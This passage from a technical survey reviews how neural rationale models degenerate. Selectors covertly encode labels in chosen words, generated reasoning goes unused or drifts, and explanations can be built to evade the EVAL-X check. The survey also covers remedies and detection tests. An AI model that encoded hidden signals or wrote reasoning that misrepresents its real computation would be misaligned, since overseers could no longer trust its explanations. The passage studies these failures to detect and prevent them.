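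One objection is that real evidence can appear in reviews of both classes. A negative review of a beer may still call its colour lovely, and the attacker could select that phrase and teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues answer with a calculation. Let *P*₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a phrase and *P*₂ the share of negative ones. If the selector picks the phrase from every positive review that has it, and the attacker does the same with negative reviews, the predictor settles on a probability of

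$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{phrase}) = 1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}$$

This is 0.75 or more for any phrase at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the predictor still learns the right direction.

The same formula implies that the attacker weakens a code but may not eliminate it. A full stop appears in every review, so *P*₁ and *P*₂ are both 1 and the predictor still gives "positive" a probability of 0.75. With a phrase found in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, that probability is 0.95. The loss on a positive review is 0.29 with the full stop and 0.05 with the phrase, so the selector now lowers its loss by choosing the phrase where it can. In practice, the method did better than this worst case. The attacker flipped a large majority of the predictor's answers under ordinary joint training, but only about half when the predictor also learned from the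 attacks.

### Training the classifier on whole texts

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, remove the situation in which a code can arise. They use a single transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models. It reads the full text and outputs class probabilities along with a mask for each class, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The classifier learns only from full texts. To train the masks, the method makes two altered copies of the text by blending each word's representation *x* with an uninformative filler *b*:

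$$x_{\text{kept}} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b, \qquad x_{\text{removed}} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot b$$

The same network then classifies both copies. Training favours masks that lead the network to predict the correct label from the first copy and give that label a low probability on the second, much as with the complement adversary. The loss on these predictions updates the network only through the pass that produced the mask. The network is never trained to classify masked texts, so it cannot learn to associate a selected full stop with a particular label. Blending also lets gradients flow through the mask without sampling, which is why the method is called differentiable.

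A second change produces longer passages. The model outputs a weight *w* and a width *σ* for each word, and each word's weight also influences its neighbours:

$$m_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i \, e^{-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big)$$

Here *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between two words. A large width spreads a high score over the surrounding phrase.

On a set of film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß compared the new method with their own versions of the earlier ones, taking as many top-scoring words from each as people had annotated. The new method's overlap with the annotations was 54.4 in F1, compared with 50.8 for joint training, 46.5 for joint training with the complement adversary and 62.6 for a model trained on human rationales. On scientific abstracts about invasive species, a harder task with ten classes, the new method scored 41.6, joint training 27.0, joint training with the adversary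 28.6 and the model trained on human rationales 50.9. Adding the adversary therefore lowered the score on the reviews and raised it only slightly on the abstracts. Part of the new method's advantage probably comes from its smoother masks and separate mask for each class rather than from avoiding degeneration, because people tend to mark whole phrases and some abstracts belong to several classes.

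Because the classifier reads the whole text, this method no longer guarantees that words outside the rationale cannot affect the prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that their rationales explain the classification instead of determining it. These rationales did well on tests that remove the highest-scoring words or keep only those words, but Brinner and Zarrieß acknowledge that word scores do not fully describe the model's reasoning.

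### How much the overlap improves

Scores on hotel reviews are the easiest to compare because several papers used the same data and selected between 8.8% and 11.6% of the words. The table gives F1 against human annotations.

| Method | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| Joint training with attacker | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| Shared encoder | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
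| Shared encoder with attacker | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |
| Frozen full-text predictor | 56.0 | 48.4 | 39.5 |

Every remedy produced higher-scoring rationales than plain joint training, and adding the attacker to a shared encoder helped little except on the service reviews. Accuracy was a poor guide to rationale quality. Joint training classified 97.5% of the service reviews correctly, compared with 94.5% for the shared encoder, but its rationales were much worse.

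All of these numbers come from overlapping teams with Wei Liu as first author, and the comparisons with the attacker used a single random seed. *Breaking Free from MMI*, a later paper by much of the same team, averaged five runs with about 15% of the words selected. On service reviews, the joint-training baseline scored 46.8 and the attacker 47.1, so the attacker's gain fell from 13.6 points to 0.3. Selecting more words does not explain the baseline's improvement, because its precision also rose, from 34.2% to 41.0%. The earlier baseline may have had poor settings or an unlucky run. The tests that start from a deliberate code are therefore better evidence than the average scores that a remedy works against degeneration.

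### When half of the evidence is enough

A selector can also stop too early without using any code, as in the review of the delicious food. If two sentences each agree with the label 90% of the time, with independent errors, the first gives 0.53 bits of information about the label and the second adds only 0.21, so the training signal for including the second is weak. The predictor's output layer weakens it further. When the correct label has a probability of 0.5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input has a size of 0.5, but at a probability of 0.98 its size is only 0.02.

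Liu and colleagues measured the effect by replacing some words in human rationales with random words from the same review. A trained predictor's loss fell as the share of genuine rationale words grew, but it fell more slowly once the share passed about 60%. Beyond that point, the selector receives only a weak signal to replace the remaining noise with evidence. These diminishing returns are common but not inevitable, because a second clue can add more than the first when neither helps alone but the two together determine the answer.

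Their alternative trains the selector to maximise the length, or norm, of the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the selected words:

$$\text{selector: } \min\; -\log \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(Z) \rVert_2, \qquad \text{predictor: } \min\; \text{cross-entropy}$$

The reason lies in the encoder's weights. Trained networks often respond strongly to only some directions in their input. In an extreme case, a layer might keep the first of two numbers and set the second to zero. It would then turn the input (3, 0) into a vector of length 3, and (0, 3) into one of length 0. Similarly, words with features the network has learned to use should produce long vectors, and other words short ones. In the replacement experiment, the norm grew faster as the share of genuine rationale words increased, which is where the loss gave little guidance.

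The table shows F1 averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets where the paper gives them in its text or tables.

| Objective for the selector | Beer appearance | Beer smell | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 66.5 (2.1) | 65.8 (10.4) | 46.8 (1.4) | 35.6 (0.8) |
| Mutual information with attacker | 67.1 (1.3) | 67.6 (2.5) | 47.1 (1.5) | 36.5 (0.7) |
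| Norm | 72.7 (2.1) | 68.7 (1.1) | 48.6 (0.6) | 39.8 (0.6) |
| Mutual information and norm | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The combined objective did best on all four datasets. This fits the explanation, because mutual information gives a strong signal early in training, when the selector has found little, and the norm gives one later.

The norm does not directly fix degeneration. With the norm alone, the selector no longer gains by encoding the label, because choosing a full stop in every review would increase the norm just as much as choosing it only in positive ones. But if the predictor has already learned to rely on an accidental pattern, that pattern may produce a long vector. The combined objective also restores the selector's incentive to encode the label.

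### Whether any remedy rules degeneration out

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) question the whole design on philosophical and experimental grounds. They contrast an honest model with a failed one of the same form, and conclude that it is unclear what kind of interpretability, if any, such models provide. Two networks can have the same structure and still differ in whether the selected words are evidence, so a model is not interpretable just because its predictor sees only the rationale. According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Zheng and colleagues also argue that some existing remedies are not guaranteed to prevent degeneration.

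Liu and colleagues largely accept this criticism. They reply that earlier remedies addressed the problem without explaining its cause, which they identify as the difference between what a word means in the data and what it means once a selector has chosen it. Their own attacker targets this difference. This partly answers the criticism, because their theory assumes an attacker that can represent any selection rule, and a real network may miss some codes.

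A more fundamental response is to prevent the predictor from learning the selector's patterns. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that joint training lets a selector encode predictions in its choice of features. Their method, REAL-X, trains the predictor to approximate the true probability of the label given any subset of the input. Given only a full stop, such a predictor would assign the label a probability of 0.5, regardless of how the selector used full stops. Brinner and Zarrieß's classifier also never learns from selections, but it is trained less on incomplete texts.

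FRESH, Jain and colleagues' method, trains the selector and predictor separately, so the selector isn't rewarded for developing a code. But the final predictor still learns from the selections, so it could pick up any regular difference between what the selector chooses in positive and in negative texts.

### Recognising the failure

High accuracy does not show that the selector chose meaningful words, since the model with 87.6% accuracy had an F1 of only 8.8. Low accuracy on new data is more informative. The colour-word model scored 5.9 points lower than a model given the full text, but a selector that chose meaningful words would also lose accuracy if its word limit were too small.

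A simple first check is to measure, for each predicted label, the fraction of each word's occurrences that the selector picks. "Lovely" appears more often in positive reviews, but a selector that picks words as evidence should pick it at a fairly similar rate wherever it refers to the right aspect. Full stops appear in all kinds of reviews, so it is suspicious if the selector picks them four times as often in positive ones. This check would miss a code based on position, so the same comparison is worth making for first and last words.

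Next, the practitioner can give the predictor the full text. Liu and colleagues did this with jointly trained models that had classified hotel reviews well from their rationales. Given the full reviews, the predictor identified only 1% of the positive ones for service and none for cleanliness. It had learned to rely on something in the selections that did not have the same meaning in ordinary text. Across five models with different settings, those with higher full-text accuracy also had better rationales. A low score does not prove that the selector and predictor have agreed on meaningless words, because the predictor has trained only on short fragments.

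Another check is to train a new classifier on the leftover words. In the beer experiments in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, this classifier reached 85.8% accuracy when the selector had received a verdict in advance, compared with 87.1% on the full text. Removing a similar number of random words gave 83.1%, so this selector had removed no more evidence than random removal would. With the adversary, accuracy on the leftover words was 73.6%. Leftover accuracy can stay high even with a good selector if the text repeats its evidence, so comparing it with random removal is more useful than the number alone.

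The most direct test is whether an independent predictor can recover the label from the selected words. Jethani and colleagues propose using EVAL-X, a predictor trained on many different subsets of the input. If the original predictor recovers the label and EVAL-X does not, the selected words are probably a code for the label.

Passing the EVAL-X test is less conclusive than failing it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed explanations for film reviews that scored above the level at which EVAL-X would flag them, even though the explanations encoded a model's predictions. One method used only the model's predictions, choosing words by how much more likely they were under the predicted label. It escaped detection at every length from 10 to 100 words. Such words are associated with the label, so an independent judge can infer the label from them, but the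 model may not have used them.

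## Training a language model to write text that a predictor needs

A selector can only pass on words from the input, whereas a generator can write any word in its vocabulary. The generator can therefore supply knowledge that the question leaves out, but it also has more ways to form a private code with the predictor. Latcinnik and Berant faced this problem in 2020, when they trained a generator on multiple-choice questions with only the correct answers as labels. Their generator reads the question without its choices and usually writes one to five words. A predictor then uses those words to choose an answer.

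Training maximises the log-likelihood of the correct answer, averaged over sampled texts. Methods that treat the text as a hidden variable average the probabilities first, then take the logarithm.

### Carrying gradients through written words

Choosing a word from a vocabulary blocks gradients just as choosing a digit in a mask does. Latcinnik and Berant therefore used the many-way form of Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. If the generator gives word *i* a probability of π, training adds random noise *g* to its logarithm and turns the totals into weights:

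$$d_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Suppose the generator can write only "fun", "food" or "beer", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. "Food" then has the highest sum of log probability and noise, so it becomes the sampled word. The weights are 0.37, 0.54 and 0.09 at a temperature τ of 1, and 0.02, 0.98 and 0.00 at a temperature of 0.1.

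The straight-through version passes only the vector for "food" to the predictor and uses the weights for the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell \approx \frac{\partial \ell(D)}{\partial D} \cdot \frac{d\, \mathrm{softmax}\left((\theta + G)/\tau\right)}{d\theta}$$

*D* is a row of digits with a 1 for the sampled word and a 0 for every other word, θ holds the generator's log-probabilities and *G* is the noise. The first factor contains one number for each word in the vocabulary, which estimates how the loss would change if the predictor's input moved slightly towards that word's vector. If the generator wrote "food" but moving towards "fun" would make the correct answer more likely, training raises the probability of "fun", whereas REINFORCE would use only the loss that followed "food".

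This calculation requires the predictor to have a vector for every word the generator can write. The generator and predictor must therefore share a vocabulary, and Latcinnik and Berant used the same language model, XLNet or GPT-2, for both.

The gradient is biased because the slope at "food" only estimates what would happen if "fun" replaced it completely. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that a lower temperature reduces the bias. The bias can be worth accepting. When Jang and colleagues trained networks with categorical variables to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit, the loss was 73.1 with REINFORCE and 59.7 with the straight-through method.

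Latcinnik and Berant tested the parts of the method on 7,625 questions such as "What is a dog?". The generator had to write one word, and the answer was one of six categories, such as "mammal" or "bird". The full method reached 84.0% accuracy, close to the 86.5% of a model that used no intermediate text. Without the straight-through step, accuracy fell to 61.0%, because the predictor had trained on mixtures of words but was tested on single words. With only the noise removed, accuracy was 84.7%, so the noise made little difference on this task.

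### Why a strong predictor ignores the text

If the predictor is a pretrained language model that sees the question, it has the same knowledge as the generator and can answer without the generator's text. The generator's early text is unlikely to help, so the predictor learns to answer without it. Once the predictor does this well, the loss barely depends on the text, and the generator gets little training signal.

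Latcinnik and Berant saw this happen on the five-choice version of CommonsenseQA. With a strong predictor and no countermeasure, the generated text was meaningless, and accuracy on the development set was 70.0% whether or not they blanked it.

Their countermeasure is a second predictor that is too weak to answer alone. It never sees the question, and its only parameters are word vectors. Its score for a choice is the average dot product between the vectors of the generated words and those of the words in the choice. With *e* for a word's vector, this is the same as comparing two averages:

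$$s_i = \frac{1}{|z|\,|a_i|} \sum_{j} \sum_{k} e_{z_j}^{\top} e_{a_{i,k}} = \bar{e}_z^{\top}\, \bar{e}_{a_i}$$

where *a* is the choice and the bars mark averages over words. This similarity predictor can do well only if the generator writes words close in meaning to the correct answer.

The design also makes it harder for the generator to pass the answer to the predictor in code. The generator does not receive the choices, so it cannot signal "the third one". The generated text and the choices use the same word vectors, so if "dog" came to mean "theatre" in the text, its vector would be misleading whenever "dog" appeared in a choice. Latcinnik and Berant warn, however, that nothing guarantees that words keep their meaning during training.

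Relying on the similarity predictor alone is costly. An ordinary end-to-end model, which reads the question and each choice together, scored 71.0%. A model that compared the choices with a single vector computed from the question scored 63.7%, and replacing that vector with written words brought the best score down to 58.0%. Latcinnik and Berant therefore trained both predictors at once:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\log p_{\text{sim}}(y \mid z) + \log p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

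Training starts with the similarity predictor and adds the strong predictor later, when the generator's words have already become informative.

### Drift, repetition and lists of words

The similarity score ignores word order, and writing "theatre" three times gives the same average as writing it once, so the score doesn't reward the generator for forming a phrase. When Latcinnik and Berant had the generator write three words for the similarity predictor, 63% of the words were repetitions.

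They tried two penalties. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained generator's probabilities for the next word and those of the original language model, which discourages drift from ordinary language. The other penalizes the probability of any word that the generator has already written:

$$-\sum_{w \,\in\, \text{words so far}} \log\left(1 - p(w \mid x, z_{\text{so far}})\right)$$

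A repeated word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. The first penalty reduced repetition from 63% to 42% and accuracy from 54.0% to 51.3%. With both penalties, repetition fell to 19% and accuracy to 49.0%. The divergence penalty did not make the phrases more coherent, perhaps because the original language models also tend to repeat themselves.

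Top-*K* output avoids repetition because the generator takes a single step and passes on its *K* most probable words, which are always different. With *K* = 3, this gave the 58.0% mentioned above, the best result with the similarity predictor alone. But the words are alternatives for the same position, so they read as a list. When asked what would use a musical instrument, the jointly trained model produced "band concert orchestra music show".

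### What the blanking test showed

The table gives the strong predictor's accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set, first with the generated text and then with that text blanked at test time. The ratings cover 50 questions and come from six graduate students, with three judging each text. A reasonable text scored 1, a somewhat reasonable one 0.5 and an unreasonable one 0.

| Training | With text | Text blanked | Human rating |
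|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, no text | – | 71.0% | – |
| Strong predictor only | 70.0% | 70.0% | – |
| Both predictors, three words with both penalties | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.72 |
| Both predictors, top five words | 70.9% | 60.7% | 0.74 |
| Generator trained to write the answer, three words | 66.7% | 56.6% | 0.60 |
| Generator trained to write the answer, up to 30 words | 66.7% | 48.4% | 0.55 |

The best joint model matched the end-to-end model and lost 10.2 points when its text was removed, so its predictor had learned to use the text. The predictor did not need it for most questions, though, since accuracy without the text was still well above the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five choices. The drop may also overstate how much the predictor relied on the text, because it was never trained with the text missing, which is a general problem with this kind of ablation test.

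The divergence penalty no longer reduced accuracy in joint training. With three words, accuracy was 69.0% without penalties and 70.0% with the divergence penalty alone or with both penalties. The strong predictor could compensate for less informative text by using the question. Consistent with this, blanking the text lowered accuracy less with both penalties (5.0 points) than with top-five output.

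The last two rows come from generators trained separately to write the correct answer, with no signal from the predictor. Their predictor depended on the text most, yet people rated that text lowest, so a predictor's heavy reliance on a text does not show that the text is good. The 30-word generator's text was often closer to ordinary prose but made less sense as a response to the question. For example, it answered a question about what people do when they don't understand something with "obsess, and obsess over."

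The ratings also provide little evidence about the quality of the explanations. The similarity predictor rewards words that resemble the answer, and the raters judged whether the words were reasonable for the question. "Theater theatre auditorium stadium venue" is a good response to a question about where to find a ticket booth and see a concert, but it gives the answer without a reason, which counts as leaking the label by the usual definition.

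For a single question, the blanking test shows how the text changed the prediction. In a version that used the top three words, the generator was asked where to store linens near one's socks and wrote "closet bedroom drawer". The predictor correctly chose "dresser drawers" with this text, but chose "home" when the text was blank. Asked what painful thing eating lunch can cause, the generator wrote "headache headaches pain", and the predictor chose "headache". Without the text, it chose the correct answer, "heartburn".

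### A correct answer that hides a gap

The generator answers before it is given the choices, so its text can reveal knowledge that a multiple-choice score hides. One question asks what a hostess who is good at her job always smiles while doing. The generator wrote "dinner eat serve food meals", and both predictors then chose the correct answer, "welcome guests".

The accuracy score counts this as a success. But the words describe a waitress's work, and Latcinnik and Berant conclude that the model does not distinguish a hostess from a waitress. It chose "welcome guests" because the wrong choices were weak. An end-to-end model would have given the same answer without showing the confusion. Their conclusion isn't certain, because five words from a single step can't include a phrase such as "greet people at the door". Asking the model directly what a hostess does would be a useful check.

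Such cases were rare. Both predictors were right on 49% of the questions, and in a sample of these the generated words scored an average of 0.94 for reasonableness. Both were wrong on 23% of the questions, where the average was 0.21. Some of these errors came from misreading the question. The generator listed "cupboard cabinet closet drawer room" when asked where one would use a folding chair "but not store one".

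On another 22% of questions, only the strong predictor was right, and the words scored 0.55. Many of these words were sensible but did not fit the answer choices. For a question about where to find a monkey in the wild, the generator wrote "wild woods bush range forest", while the choices included Thailand and a zoo.

### Self-talk, which trains nothing

In the same year, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) published *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, which obtains background knowledge from a language model without training it. One of their examples asks which of two graduates, Brett and Ian, found a job less quickly, in a context that mentions an internship. The procedure has three steps:

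1. The language model completes prepared openings such as "What is the purpose of", producing five questions of its own for each opening. One result is "What is the purpose of the internship?"
2. It answers each question ten times, starting from a matching opening. One answer is "The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs". These answers are the clarifications.
3. A language model, possibly a different one, scores each choice together with each clarification. The choice with the best single score wins.

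The score is the average number of bits the model needs per token, so lower is better:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_i \; \min_{c} \; \mathrm{CE}(x, a_i, c)$$

where *c* is a clarification. Suppose two clarifications give "Ian" scores of 3.2 and 2.7, and give "Brett" scores of 2.9 and 3.0. "Ian" wins because of the second clarification alone, although both names average 2.95.

With no training, the two models cannot develop a private code, but nothing pushes the clarifications to be true or relevant. The table compares self-talk with two baselines that use the same kind of scoring, one without clarifications and one with clarifications from COMeT, a model trained on a collection of everyday situations with their causes and effects. Figures are accuracy on the test set, or on the development set for COPA.

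| Benchmark | Subject | No clarifications | Self-talk | COMeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Causes and results | 53.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| MC-TACO | Time | 50.6% | 58.0% | 55.6% |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 41.1% | 43.9% | 45.3% |
| PIQA | Physical tasks | 63.4% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| WinoGrande | Ambiguous references | 54.8% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | General knowledge | 34.0% | 26.9% | 36.2% |

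Self-talk clearly improved scores on four of the six benchmarks, made almost no difference on WinoGrande and lowered scores on CommonsenseQA. Each figure comes from the combination of language models that did best on the development data, which overstates some of the gains. Averaged over scoring models, the gain on COPA was between 4.4 and 7.8 points, depending on which language model wrote the clarifications, rather than the 13 points from the selected combination. The loss on CommonsenseQA was 3 to 4 points for every language model that wrote clarifications.

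The selection rule probably contributes to that loss, because one favourable clarification can be enough to select a wrong choice, and each CommonsenseQA question has four wrong choices. Shwartz and colleagues also found that harmful clarifications for this benchmark often supplied a correct answer other than the labelled one.

They then asked crowd workers to judge clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Among those that were at least understandable, the workers judged about 60% factually correct and only 40% helpful for answering the question. These figures combine clarifications from language models, COMeT and other knowledge sources. A text can therefore correct a model's prediction without giving a person any reason to believe that prediction. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that some of the clarifications merely contained words that made the right choice more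 probable.

### Which problems persist

Both systems are now outdated. Current models write fluent paragraphs, so getting lists of words instead of sentences is no longer a problem, and reinforcement learning has largely replaced the straight-through step for training long texts. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) still uses the Gumbel trick. It applies the trick to reasoning made of "soft" tokens, which are blends of word vectors, so that reinforcement learning can treat the noise as the model's action. The predictor can still ignore the text, the text can still drift, and a right answer can still come with false text.

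The first of these reappears in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, where Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. They cut the reasoning short at successive points, forced an answer each time and compared its probability with the probability after the full reasoning. On 18 tasks the difference was close to zero, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote anything. Where the reasoning was both unused and uninformative, models trained to answer directly did slightly better on average.

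*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger predictor than the 2020 work. One language model wrote reasoning and then answered from that reasoning alone, with the question removed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training raised accuracy from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version that kept the question. Across five tasks, accuracy averaged 66.6% without the question and 70.2% with it, though on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, removing the question lowered accuracy by 13 points.

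Damaging the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 8.9 points more when the model could not see the question than when it could. The design makes this largely inevitable, since a model that cannot see the question has nothing else to read. The reasoning also became more useful to other language models, including the much smaller GPT-2, as training went on, which is better evidence that it is not a code only the trained model can read. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for predicting the answer. The model could still work out the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterwards.

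A milder option is to let the predictor see the question but reward text that would work without it. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the reasoning, then had a separate model, GPT-4o mini, answer once from the reasoning alone and once with the question as well. They added a reward when the two answers matched. This reward made the reasoning clearer and more influential, and accuracy stayed about the same. The generator could exploit the reward by copying the question into the reasoning, but the improvement remained when they also removed paraphrases of the question. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly rewards reasoning that helps a frozen model carry out the task, provided the reasoning also meets a written rubric. Like the frozen predictor that judges selected words, this model cannot learn a new code.

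Drift from ordinary language has become a larger concern as models write more. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that rewarding only correct answers places no upper limit on drift, whereas training on a fixed collection of texts does. They also trained three small models on GSM8K and had other models guess each final answer from part of the reasoning, without the question. For two models, reasoning learned through rewards was harder to follow than reasoning learned from written solutions. The third model's reasoning stayed about as readable; that model could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering.

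Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift limits the highest achievable reward. They measure drift over the reasoning and the answer together, so a model that wrote ordinary reasoning but became completely certain of its answer would count as having drifted without limit. The result is therefore weaker than a general proof that penalties like Latcinnik and Berant's reduce accuracy. Sullivan and Koller do not establish how much a practical limit would reduce the reward.

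A model can write false text beside a right answer even when its supervision is strong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial mathematics problems with valid worked solutions. A program could check every step the models wrote. On problems harder than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and more than half of these faulty solutions had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Training on solutions with lightly shuffled words gave 60.1% accuracy on the hardest problems, compared with 58.0% for clean solutions, although none of the reasoning it produced passed the check.

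## Taking training rationales from other models and related tasks

A model can also learn from rationales that nobody wrote for its task. In distant supervision, a program collects candidate rationales from other models or from ordinary text, filters out those that look unhelpful, and trains a generator on the rest. *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision* (Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) applied this procedure to defeasible inference, in which new information, called an update, makes a conclusion more or less likely. In one example, the update "The woman is carrying shopping bags" strengthens the conclusion that a woman walking through a shopping outlet is buying goods. The existing dataset labelled each update as a strengthener or a weakener but gave no reasons.

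### Collecting and filtering the candidates

Brahman and colleagues first used a classifier's attention weights to find the important phrases in each conclusion and update. They then collected candidates from these sources:

- **GPT-2** completed openings such as "The purpose of" or "The relationship between", followed by the important phrases.
- **A knowledge-enhanced GPT-2** did the same after further training on everyday facts from the database ConceptNet, rewritten as sentences such as "A glass of milk is used for drinking".
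- **COMeT**, the model of causes and effects that Shwartz and colleagues also used, generated preconditions of the conclusion and consequences of the update.
- **T5**, a language model trained on the human explanations in e-SNLI, explained whether the original scene and the update together entailed or contradicted the conclusion. A variant received only the important phrases.

The ideal filter would be a classifier that predicts the update's label with the help of a rationale, but training one requires rationales already known to be good. Brahman and colleagues avoided this circle by training a classifier on e-SNLI instead. It gave each candidate *r* the score

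$$\text{score}(r) = p(\text{label} \mid \text{scene} + \text{update},\; r,\; \text{conclusion})$$

where the label is "entailment" for a strengthener and "contradiction" for a weakener. This is an approximation, since a weakener can make a conclusion less likely without contradicting it. For each update they kept the top 10% of candidates, about eight on average. The resulting dataset had 731,579 training examples and about 31,000 more for development and testing.

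The filter always keeps the best tenth, even when every candidate is poor. It also favours text that points clearly to the label, whether or not the text gives a reason. Crowd workers rated a sample of the rationales that passed and judged only 8.7% of those for strengtheners and 11.8% of those for weakeners explanatory.

| Source | Explanatory, strengtheners | Explanatory, weakeners |
|---|---|---|
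| GPT-2 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Knowledge-enhanced GPT-2 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| COMeT | 14.6% | 8.2% |
| T5 trained on e-SNLI | 63.4% | 64.4% |
| T5, important phrases only | 17.6% | 30.8% |

### Templates triggered by the label

Brahman and colleagues trained two language models, BART-L and GPT2-XL, on this dataset. In the easiest setting, the model received the update and its label and only had to explain them. In the joint settings, it had to produce the label or the update along with the rationale. BLEU measures word overlap with the automatically collected rationales.

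| Setting | Model | BLEU | Explanatory, strengtheners | Explanatory, weakeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a known label | BART-L | 13.2 | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| Explain a known label | GPT2-XL | 33.0 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Predict the label and explain | BART-L | 24.5 | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Predict the label and explain | GPT2-XL | 27.9 | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Write the update and explain | BART-L | 25.2 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
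| Write the update and explain | GPT2-XL | 23.9 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Given a known label, GPT2-XL scored more than twice as high as BART-L on overlap with the reference texts, but almost none of its rationales were explanatory. About nine in ten of the reference texts were not explanatory either, so a model could score well by writing similar non-explanatory text.

BART-L did much better than its training data, mostly by writing in the style of the e-SNLI explanations. Crowd workers judged 160 of its rationales explanatory, and all but about six of these followed one of a few templates. For strengtheners, 65% had the form "[update] implies [conclusion]" or the reverse. For weakeners, 65% said that something cannot be both one thing and another. A model with access to the label can choose a matching template and copy phrases into it, but the template then leaks the label. Sometimes the result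 was nonsense, such as "The group is on vacation is a rephrasing of resort".

The joint models had no given label to rely on in this way, and their explanatory rates were between 0.5% and 8.5%. Some of this drop may come from wrong predictions, which leave the model with no correct label to explain.

Filtering mainly made the rationales more accurate. When Brahman and colleagues trained BART-L on randomly chosen candidates instead of filtered ones, the share of rationales that workers judged factually correct fell from 55% to 39.5% for strengtheners and from 58% to 25% for weakeners. The share judged explanatory barely changed for strengtheners (49%) and fell to 26% for weakeners. Training on the T5 rationales alone gave similar explanatory shares, 50.5% and 29%, so the other sources contributed little on this measure.

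The method needed no new human rationales, but its most useful source of rationales and its filter were both trained on the human explanations in e-SNLI. The two tasks are also closely related, because the scenes and conclusions in this experiment came from SNLI, the dataset to which e-SNLI adds explanations. The experiment therefore shows that human explanations can be reused for a related task, but not that a model can do without them.

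### Mining reasons from ordinary text

In *RATIONALYST*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for rationales that ordinary writing leaves unstated. For example, if Harry uses magic outside school in a story and is then punished, the unstated rationale is that people who break rules get punished. They used the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate such rationales within documents from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code and other text. They did the same for the answers in GSM8K and in ECQA, a set of commonsense questions.

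Here a rationale passes the filter if it makes the text that follows easier to predict. For a rationale *r* inserted before word *i*, the improvement is

$$\Delta(r) = \sum_{k \ge 0} 0.9^k \left[\log p(x_{i+k} \mid r, x_{<i+k}) - \log p(x_{i+k} \mid x_{<i+k})\right]$$

so nearby words count most. Suppose a rationale raises the probability of the next word from 0.2 to 0.6 and changes nothing after it. The improvement is 1.10, which passes the threshold for ECQA (0.5) but not the one for GSM8K (1.2). Jiang and colleagues set these two thresholds with 100 hand-labelled examples, so that about 95% of the surviving rationales would be accurate. For the Pile, they accepted any improvement and did not check accuracy.

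About 14,000 rationales from the question sets and 65,000 from the Pile survived filtering. The pass rate was 29.8% for candidates from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site where people already explain things, and 2.9% for those from general web pages. StackExchange supplied about half of the 65,000 Pile rationales.

Jiang and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama on these rationales and used it to guide a solver. At each step, the solver proposes several continuations, the trained model writes a rationale, and the solver proceeds with the continuation that is most probable given this rationale. Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, by 2.1 to 5.7 points. Asking the untrained Llama to rank the continuations gave no improvement on GSM8K or ECQA, so the gain did not come just from having several continuations to choose from.

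However, the rationales helped only when they were used to rank steps. With rationales mined from GSM8K alone, accuracy on GSM8K was 80.3% when they were used for ranking and 77.5% when the solver read them before writing its next step. Without any rationales, it was 77.6%. Jiang and colleagues found that flawed rationales led the solver into errors when it read them, but did less harm when used for ranking.

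### Learning from a larger model

Much current work takes its rationales from a larger language model. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the standard procedure. A teacher model writes a rationale and an answer for each training question, a filter keeps the rationale if the answer matches the label, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce what remains.

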